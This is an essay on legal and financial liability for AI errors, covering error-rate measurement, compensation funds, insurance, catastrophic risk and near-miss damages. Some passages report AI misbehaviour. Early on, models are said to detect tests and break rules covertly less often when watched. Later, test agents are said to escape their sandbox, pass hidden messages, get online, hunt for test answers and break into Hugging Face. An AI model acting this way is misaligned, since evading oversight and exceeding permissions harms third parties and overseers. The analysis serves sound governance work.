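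Developers can also tune a model to a test, even without meaning to cheat. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tried 27 model versions on a popular public ranking before launching Llama 4. Picking the best of many results makes a model look better than it is. If 27 versions all make 20 serious errors per 100,000 uses, and a developer tests each on 100,000 questions, the lowest error count will average about 12. Test questions also leak into training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a well-known coding test after finding that leading models could reproduce some of its solutions from memory.

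A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, but not as well as people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models covertly broke rules less often when they believed they were in a test. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, making tests before release less reliable. Recognising a test probably has less effect on factual mistakes, because a model that doesn't know the safe dose of a drug won't learn it by noticing the test. But the model could make fewer mistakes during a test by refusing more questions than it does afterwards.

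In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A company could similarly design a product to make fewer errors when it is being tested, so a regulator that charges by error rate should measure errors in samples of real use wherever it can, and keep any test questions secret.

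### Payments that can cope with uncertainty

A regulator can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using a sequential method that the statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s. To distinguish a rate of 20 serious errors per 100,000 uses from a rate of 25, the regulator would keep a running score, adding 0.223 for each serious error and subtracting 5 for each 100,000 uses checked. It would act if the score rose above 2.77 and clear the tool if it fell below −1.56. On average it would reach a decision after about 250,000 uses if the true rate was 20 and 330,000 if it was 25, compared with 535,000 for a test whose size is fixed in advance. It would usually catch a tool that made 50 errors per 100,000 uses within about 50,000 uses. But these numbers of checks are still large for a product that changes every two months.

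Another approach is to charge the developer according to the highest error rate that the data can't rule out, which gives it a reason to collect better evidence. A company with 20 serious errors in 100,000 uses would pay as if its rate were 29 per 100,000, and one with 200 in a million would pay as if its rate were 22.5 per 100,000. Small companies would therefore pay more per use, even if their tools were just as safe.

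*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative upper bounds on an error rate can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that they can make comparisons between options incoherent. For a new tool with no errors in 3,000 uses, the upper bound is 1,000 errors per million uses. A hospital that compared this bound with its nurses' known rate of 600 per million would reject the tool, although it had never harmed anybody. A cautious bound makes more sense for deciding how much insurance a company must carry than for deciding which product is safer.

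The design of the payment matters more than either of these refinements. Suppose the law fines any company whose product makes more than 25 serious errors per 100,000 uses. If the product is used 100,000 times a year, a company with a true rate of 20 would be fined by chance about one year in nine, while one with a true rate of 30 would avoid the fine about one year in five.

If the payment instead rises by the same amount with every error, nobody has to decide whether the company's error rate is above a threshold. Auditors could check a random 5% of the medical tool's million answers, and the regulator could charge $2m for each serious error they found. That is the $100,000 of harm per error multiplied by 20, because the auditors check one answer in 20. They would find ten errors on average, so the company would pay an average of $20m, the full cost of the harm. Each error it prevented would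 save it $100,000 on average. The checking would cost about $830,000 instead of $9m, but the auditors would not know the tool's error rate precisely.

However, the bill would typically vary by about $6m from year to year. A large company or its insurer could absorb that, but a start-up might not. Under an excess-harm rule, the regulator would also have to give refunds in good years, as in the earlier example of a monitoring programme.

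Under a smooth payment, random measurement mistakes cancel out over time, but bias doesn't. If auditors overlook half the errors, the company pays for half the harm. It therefore matters who picks and pays the auditors, as the states that manipulated their food aid figures showed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

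Per-incident liability doesn't require knowing how many answers the tool gave, and updates don't restart any count, because each claim concerns the version that gave the answer. The patient's medical records also show what the advice did, which auditors can't see from transcripts. But the patient still has to notice the error and prove that it caused the injury, and someone who stayed home with a heart attack may never suspect the tool. Auditors could make the company contact anyone they found had received a dangerous answer, but an audit of 5% of answers would reach only about ten of the 200 people harmed.

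## Who pays for the errors that a standard allows?

A company can meet an accurately measured error standard and still injure people who get no compensation. If a medical advice tool is used a million times a year and the standard allows 200 serious errors per million uses, the tool can injure 200 people a year without its maker owing them anything. Those people face the same hospital bills and lost wages as the victims of a careless doctor. A stricter standard would reduce the number of injuries, but the people still injured would get no compensation either.

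Suppose the best doctor in the country makes 300 serious errors per million consultations, and the tool makes fewer. The tool tells a woman with an unusual heart attack to rest at home, and the damage to her heart costs her $100,000. Any competent doctor would have sent her to hospital.

### Does the company owe her anything?

Some legal philosophers think that whoever causes harm should compensate the victim, even if they behaved well. Richard Epstein defended a version of this view in 1973. The standard example is Vincent v. Lake Erie (1910), in which a crew kept a ship tied to someone else's dock through a violent storm. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for damage to the dock. Like the crew, the tool's maker carries on knowing that other people will suffer damage. But the woman used the tool for her own benefit, and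 it exposed her to less risk than a doctor would have. Her claim is also weaker if she would have stayed at home without the tool, because then it failed to help her but did her no harm.

Others think that people owe payment only for wrongdoing. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that the loss from an accident should generally stay with the person who suffers it. Offering a tool that is safer than any doctor isn't wrong, so on this view the company owes the woman nothing. This is hard to reconcile with how courts treat doctors, whose lapses they rarely excuse. She would have had a good claim against a doctor who gave her the same advice, but under this view she has none against the company because its tool is safer.

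A defender could answer that the patient made a good trade. If doctors pay for only a tenth of the harm they do, as the earlier example assumed for nurses, a consultation with the best doctor leaves her with $27 of uncompensated expected harm. The tool leaves her with $20 even if its maker pays nothing. This answer works only for people who chose to use the tool, and only because so few injured patients sue their doctors.

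The case for spreading losses doesn't depend on anyone's conduct. In a 1944 lawsuit over an exploding soda bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that an injury can overwhelm one person, while the maker can insure against it and pass the cost on to the public. Adding $20 to the price of each use would pay all 200 victims in full. Most people would probably rather pay $20 than run a 1-in-5,000 risk of losing $100,000, if the money reached victims cheaply. But a patient whose heart attack involved no bad advice has the same bills, so Traynor's argument supports general insurance at least as well as it supports liability.

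### Paying victims without suing the maker

The money a maker pays for its errors can give it a reason to be careful without going to the victims. Lawsuits use the same payment for both purposes, at a high cost. David Studdert and colleagues found in 2006 that each dollar of compensation in American malpractice claims came with 54 cents of costs for lawyers, experts and courts, some of it out of the patient's share.

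Health insurance avoids most of that cost because nobody has to establish why the patient is ill, but it doesn't replace lost wages. American disability benefits replace only part of them. They average roughly $1,600 a month and go to people who are too ill to do substantial work for at least a year.

New Zealand has gone furthest in replacing lawsuits. Since 1974 a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries whoever was at fault, and people with covered injuries can't sue for compensation. The scheme pays for treatment and, after the first week, 80% of lost earnings. Since 2005 patients injured by medical treatment haven't had to show that anyone made a mistake. But the scheme generally excludes illness, and it covers treatment injuries only if a registered health professional gave or directed the treatment. The woman would probably qualify if a clinic had used the tool to diagnose her,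 but not if she had consulted it at home, in which case she could still sue.

Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson reported in 2006 that administration took about 10% of the scheme's spending, compared with 50% to 60% in malpractice systems elsewhere. The scheme as a whole isn't cheap, though. It ran a deficit of NZ$7.2bn in the year to June 2024, largely because it raised its estimate of the future cost of existing claims. It also misses most eligible patients. Peter Davis and colleagues estimated in 2002 that there were roughly 30 potentially eligible medical injuries for every successful claim.

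Denmark's patient compensation scheme pays if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury, which the woman could easily show. It also pays for some unavoidable injuries that are much rarer and more serious than a patient should have to endure. Officials have generally taken "rare" to mean a risk below about 2%, so the few patients injured by a safer tool have a stronger claim under this test.

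Care could decline if nobody has to pay for being careless. In New Zealand, reviewers found that 12.9% of hospital admissions in 1998 involved harm from treatment. Similar reviews found 10.8% in England and 16.6% in Australia, where patients can sue, but the reviews' methods differed, so the comparison is weak. The evidence from roads is better but conflicting. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that restricting lawsuits between drivers increased road deaths by about 6% in the American states that did it. Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no effect.

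An error-rate charge could preserve the incentive that these schemes remove. Cooter and Porat's flat tax of $20m a year on the tool's maker could go into a fund, giving it $100,000 for each of the 200 victims. If the maker injured 400 people, the excess-harm charge would add another $20m, and the fund could still pay everyone in full.

| Scheme | Does the woman get paid? | Who pays? | Does the maker pay more if it makes more errors? |
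|---|---|---|---|
| Health and disability insurance | In part, if she has it | Policyholders and taxpayers | No |
| New Zealand's scheme | Probably, if a clinic used the tool | Workers and taxpayers | No |
| Denmark's scheme | Probably, if a clinic used the tool | Health authorities and their insurers | No |
| Flat tax and excess-harm charge, paid into a fund | Yes, if she claims | The maker | Yes, above the benchmark |

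The fund would have to decide which patients the tool had hurt, a decision that an error-rate rule doesn't require. It could be generous with doubtful claims without changing the maker's incentives, because the regulator would set the maker's bill from its own count of errors.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

If a clinic uses the tool, either the clinic or the developer could have prevented the woman's injury. De Chiara and colleagues model a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must choose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth V to the professional, but with probability q it does harm H to someone else and reduces the professional's reputation by d. An AI tool advises on whether the risk is worth taking. The tool is reliable and gives the right answer with probability p. Otherwise, its answer is a coin toss. The professional can spend k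 on checking, which catches a hallucination with probability m. The developer can pay to raise p, but buyers can't see whether it has done so.

If the professional is liable, checking and decisions are as good as they can be. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional may follow the tool's advice without checking it. Making the professional liable is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to checking. If nobody checks under either rule, professional liability only removes the developer's reason to improve the tool.

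The best rule changes with the tool's reliability, as one of their charts shows with illustrative values (V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2). A liable professional ignores the tool if its reliability is below 14%, checks its favourable answers between 14% and 89%, and trusts them above that. With the chart's cost of improving accuracy, deployer liability gives the better overall result until the freely available technology reaches a reliability of about 65%, when the tool is right about 83% of the time. Beyond that, developer liability is better, although a liable professional would still check, because checking adds less as hallucinations become rarer and the developer's investment is then worth more than the checks it displaces.

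The result depends heavily on the tool's accuracy being hidden. De Chiara and colleagues show that if everyone could see it, making the deployer liable would be enough, because clinics would pay more for a better tool. Published audits of error rates could therefore partly replace developer liability. The model also assumes that both parties can pay for all the harm, but many clinics couldn't.

One compromise is to make the deployer pay for errors in answers it didn't check and the developer pay for errors in answers it did. In the model, this rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. Better checking can also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent errors, because the developer expects professionals to catch them.

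Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, assume that buyers respond to a tool's accuracy but may overrate it. If buyers judge the accuracy correctly, it is best to make them pay for all errors, because the developer then bears the cost through a lower price. If they overrate it, they put too little thought into their own decisions, and the developer can exploit their mistake. Shifting some liability to the developer may then help, though it sometimes makes the tool less accurate.

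Overrating a tool matters more when the tool is good. A doctor who believes that a 99% accurate tool is 99.5% accurate expects only half of the errors it makes. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that people's ability to oversee a system decays when the system is good, whereas De Chiara and colleagues treat that ability as fixed. Both points strengthen the case for moving liability towards developers as tools improve.

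Increasing the deployer's liability doesn't always make the deployer more cautious. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who use a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients and who are liable when it leads to the wrong treatment. As liability rises, doctors can go from overusing the tool to underusing it, and then back to overusing it, because the developer changes the design in response. These results are theoretical, and nobody has tested them in real clinics.

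In practice, contracts usually decide how companies split the cost of errors. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other leading developers offer similar terms. Under such a cap, a clinic that pays a developer $60,000 a year and owes injured patients $1m could recover at most $60,000 from the developer. Developers often cover copyright claims as an exception to the cap, but they make no exception for bodily injury.

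The patient can still try to sue the developer. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that product liability law is hard to apply to model providers, while the employee who approved the last step is exposed to liability. The patient is most likely to sue the clinic or its doctor, who may have had the least influence over the error.

### Insurers are excluding AI

A clinic in that position would normally turn to its liability insurer. Most existing policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default, which insurers call silent coverage. In January 2026 the Verisk subsidiary that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The insurer Berkley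 has written an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of business policy. CSIS quotes wording that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim merely because the other side alleged that AI was involved.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Insurers may not use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its own. A Verisk executive told Carrier Management in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers under the ordinary rules. A month later, Rosanes (2026),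 in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, wrote that most insurers were still silent on AI.

Insurers have reason to hesitate because premiums depend on past claims, and there are few. CSIS notes that the known losses from confident AI falsehoods range from a few hundred dollars for Air Canada to claims of more than $100m against Google. Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer uses or who checks the output. If a policy excludes such errors, the clinic still owes the woman the same amount but is less likely to be able to pay it. Britain's rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim first, works only because vehicles must have insurance.

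### Insurance against a high error rate

While some insurers withdraw, others sell policies that pay when a model is less accurate than its seller promised. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered this kind of cover since 2018, now under the name aiSure. In February 2026 it partnered with the insurer Mosaic to sell AI developers and vendors a version with a limit of €15m.

The seller of a model guarantees a level of accuracy to its customer, and the insurer covers what the seller owes if the model falls short. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples. A seller might guarantee that a fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions, that a factory inspection system will catch 95% of defects, or that a property valuation model will come within 10% of the sale price. The policy states the threshold, and the parties compare the model's predictions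 with what happened. Before selling the cover, the insurer needs past data to judge whether the guarantee is realistic.

Suppose a shop faces $50m of attempted fraud a year and has a detector guaranteed to catch 98% of it. If the detector catches only 95%, the shop loses $2.5m instead of the $1m that the guarantee allows. A policy that covers the shortfall pays $1.5m, which is an excess-harm rule written into a private contract. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a guarantee to catch every fraud, with a payment for each one missed. That guarantee is per-incident liability by contract and would pay the full $2.5m. Munich Re sells both kinds of guarantee, presumably at different prices.

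Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists customers including MKIII, which sells lending models to credit unions; Barkr, which values luxury goods used as loan collateral; and the maker of an earthquake warning system. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports that Armilla, a specialist firm backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, sells cover for AI failures with limits of $25m or more per organisation. CSIS puts the highest limit among specialist insurers like Armilla at $50m.

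Most of these buyers can easily count errors. A missed fraud appears in the accounts, and a house's sale price can be compared with the model's estimate, so both sides can soon see whether the model was as accurate as promised. A clinic, by contrast, may never learn that a patient it sent home had a heart attack. In these buyers' contracts, the loss from an error also usually falls on the buyer, who can negotiate the threshold. But a guarantee to catch 98% of frauds doesn't protect honest shoppers whose payments the detector blocks, and the seller could meet it by blocking more payments, including honest ones.

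The same gap would leave the woman unpaid. If the clinic bought a tool with a guaranteed limit of 200 serious errors per million uses and the tool stayed within it, the policy would pay nothing. If the tool exceeded it, the money would go to the clinic, and she would receive some only if the clinic owed her damages. Munich Re says its cover doesn't require anyone to be legally liable, so an insurer could in principle pay patients directly for each serious error. The premium for this tool would have to be at least $20 a use, and the clinic would have little reason to buy the policy unless patients demanded it or the law required it.

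## What can be done about errors too rare or too large to have a rate?

The medical advice tool's injuries are common enough to count and small enough to insure, but some AI failures may be too rare and too large for that. A system might shut down a city's power grid or help someone make a biological weapon only once, so nobody could measure an error rate beforehand. The harm could also be more than its developer and any insurer could pay for.

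### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $100bn in assets. The expected harm is $1bn a year, but the developer can't lose more than $100bn, so under per-incident liability it expects to pay only $100m a year. A precaution that removes the risk for $300m a year is worth more than three times its price, yet the developer would lose $200m a year by taking it. The developer also gains nothing from a safeguard that cuts the harm from $1 trillion to $200bn, because it would go bankrupt either way.

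A fine for a high error rate has the same limit, and the regulator would have no measured rate to base it on. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

### One fault, many victims

The average is also a poor guide to the worst day if errors are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. Suppose one medical tool injures 200 people every year, scattered across its users. Another has a 10% chance each year of a faulty update that injures 2,000 people before anyone notices, and otherwise injures nobody. Both average 200 injuries a year, but an auditor who watched the second for five years would have a 59% chance of seeing no injuries.

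The bad year would cost $200m at $100,000 per injury. If the second tool's maker has $50m, it can pay only a quarter of that, so its expected bill is $5m a year instead of $20m. Insurance helps less than usual, because an insurer that covers many clinics using the same tool gets all their claims at once.

Ordinary software already fails this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4bn, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

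### Charging for near-misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts collect part of the cost in advance, when smaller incidents reveal the larger risk.

Weil's proposal in *Your AI Breaks It?* starts with strict liability, which American courts already apply to activities that are dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. He argues that negligence is too narrow for advanced AI, because courts judge how carefully people carry out an activity and rarely whether they should do it at all. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for negligence, even if it knew that its safeguards might fail.

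Weil then adds punitive damages for near-misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the system deceives people in ways its makers never intended, and a more capable system might have hidden its deception until it could do far more harm. He would make the company pay for that risk too.

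The right amount to charge for each near-miss depends on how many occur for each disaster. In the earlier example, the developer could pay $100bn of the $1 trillion, which leaves $900bn to collect from near-misses.

| Near-misses per disaster | How often one happens | Extra damages for each | Can the developer pay? | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every year | $0.9bn | Yes | $1bn |
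| 100 | Every 10 years | $9bn | Yes | $1bn |
| 10 | Every 100 years | $90bn | Barely | $1bn |
| 2 | Every 500 years | $450bn | No | $0.3bn |

If there are at least ten near-misses per disaster, the developer faces the full expected harm and would buy the $300m precaution, but with only two it would have no clear reason to. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near-misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as the FDA approves drugs.

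He would also make developers carry liability insurance. The version in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Insurance increases how much victims can collect and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer.

### The objections

Courts would have to base the extra damages on a disaster that didn't happen. If one expert thinks there are 100 near-misses for each disaster and another thinks there are 10,000, the extra damages are either $9bn or $90m, and a jury has no good way to choose between them. In the audit scheme, random errors cancelled out over many payments, but a developer might face only one or two of these verdicts. A regulator could set fixed amounts for different kinds of near-miss, as workers' compensation does for injuries. The amounts would still be guesses, but companies would know them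 in advance.

American courts would also resist awards this large. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Adding $9bn to the few million dollars in compensation for the victims of the drug trial would far exceed that ratio. A legislature might avoid the problem by making the payment a charge owed to the state, which would also stop a handful of victims from receiving billions.

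Over-deterrence is a more general worry. Wentworth, who opposes most punitive damages, might accept these because the victims of a large enough disaster can't sue. But a commenter on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* points out that a single extreme event can bankrupt a company whose product does more good than harm. Damages for a near-miss could also bankrupt such a company if a court overestimates the risk.

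Companies might also learn to prevent the near-misses without preventing the disasters. The drug-trial company could block the particular messages its system used to manipulate people and leave the system just as prone to deceive. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and proposes charging most for the kinds of harm that a company can reduce only by also reducing the risk of disaster. That is sensible, but the court would also have to estimate how much reducing each kind of harm reduces that risk.

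The amount insurers can cover is also limited. Specialist firms that sell AI cover offer at most about $50m, and the world's reinsurers together have less than $1 trillion in capital. If no insurer will sell the required cover, the requirement effectively bans the product. A ban may be right for a system that is too dangerous to insure, but insurers also refuse risks simply because they have no data.

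The nuclear industry partly solved this by pooling. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator buys insurance and must also contribute if any other operator has a large accident. This makes about $16bn available, and the act caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it helps to compensate victims but removes the incentive to prevent harm above the cap. He adds that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

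Some harms fall outside any version of his proposal. The Institute for Law & AI explains that if one developer's release pushes its rivals to rush, and a rival's system then causes a disaster, nobody could plausibly sue the first developer.

### Acting before the harm

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Regulators have several tools that don't depend on anyone being able to pay damages.

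Licensing lets a regulator stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But for licensing to work, the regulator must know what a safe system looks like.

A safety case moves that work to the company, which must argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The Senate negotiators were also discussing something similar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

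A safety case can cover risks too small to measure. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any single cause, which no test programme could confirm. Instead, they calculate the expected rate from the failure rates of individual parts. The calculation depends heavily on backup parts failing independently, and copies of one AI model may fail together.

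Near-miss reporting gives regulators data on smaller failures. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Weil's proposal conflicts with this approach, because a company that faces $9bn for a near-miss has a strong reason to hide it. A law could combine the two by charging companies much more for near-misses they hide than for those they report.

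Finally, a rule can require a company to stop using a system after a defined warning event. The Boeing 737 Max shows the value of defining the event in advance. After a Max crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second crash killed 157 people five months later.

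A bill in the US House would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend a model, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That ability alone wouldn't settle when they must use it. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, and the office puts the maximum penalty at $20m a day.

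### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. They were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and many looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

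An investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing. It detected the wider activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", locked away the model and delayed other training.

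Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but those losses are probably small compared with the harm a similar group of agents could do to a hospital or a bank. The episode is therefore close to what Weil means by a near miss.

| Approach | What it would have required | When it could have taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to release a model | Approval before sale | Never, because OpenAI wasn't going to release this one |
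| Safety case for internal tests | Evidence that the agents couldn't get out | Before the tests, if a reviewer had found the weaknesses |
| Near-miss reporting | A report of the unauthorised internet access | Late May |
| Stopping rule | A halt until someone had explained that access | Late May, or 5 July at the latest |
| Weil's punitive damages | Payment for the wider risk | After July, though the threat might have prompted more care before |

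The dates for reporting and stopping are optimistic. According to OpenAI, the managers who handled the July incident didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so a rule would have helped only if the people who saw the signs in May had recognised them as a warning event.

An error rate for serious break-ins would have been useless, since it would probably have been zero until July. It's also unclear what to count. The 700 agents shared discoveries and were mostly copies of one model, so this was closer to one failure than to 700.

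The rate of smaller violations would have been more informative. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during the run. An overall average could still have hidden the danger. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. A regulator could therefore have used the rate as a warning, especially on tasks that seemed impossible, but not to set a price, because nobody knows how many such violations come before a disaster.

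### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has yet tested these claims.

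The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

That penalty has little connection to the harm or the risk, and the total depends on what the court counts. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. If it counted misleading statements, they could owe far more. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and fined the company $344m. An appeals court later cut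 the fine to $302m.

The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If so, a charge based on the company's published count would have missed about two-thirds of them. The court orders may therefore matter more than the penalties, because they could require better monitoring regardless of the count.

### What the Senate proposals would add

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded to the rogue-agent incidents with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Press reports from early October differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the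 bill.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a known and serious risk, so it's harder to prove than negligence. Hugging Face could probably already sue for ordinary negligence, and the warning signs in May would be its best evidence under either test. The criminal penalties would make a bigger difference. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI because prosecutors may have to prove intent. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff intended the break-in.

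According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm asked Congress to go further and let people sue developers and deployers for losses from an AI agent's cyberattack, with strict liability for serious injury or death. Hugging Face could sue under this proposal, but strict liability would not apply because nobody was physically hurt.

Sen. Josh Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, from 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims, according to his office. It might not cover the July incident, since OpenAI never sold the model mainly responsible. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

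These proposals would mostly help people recover losses that a developer can afford to pay. As reported, none of them would require insurance or a payment for the wider risk that a near miss reveals, so a developer with $100bn would still have little more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100bn one.
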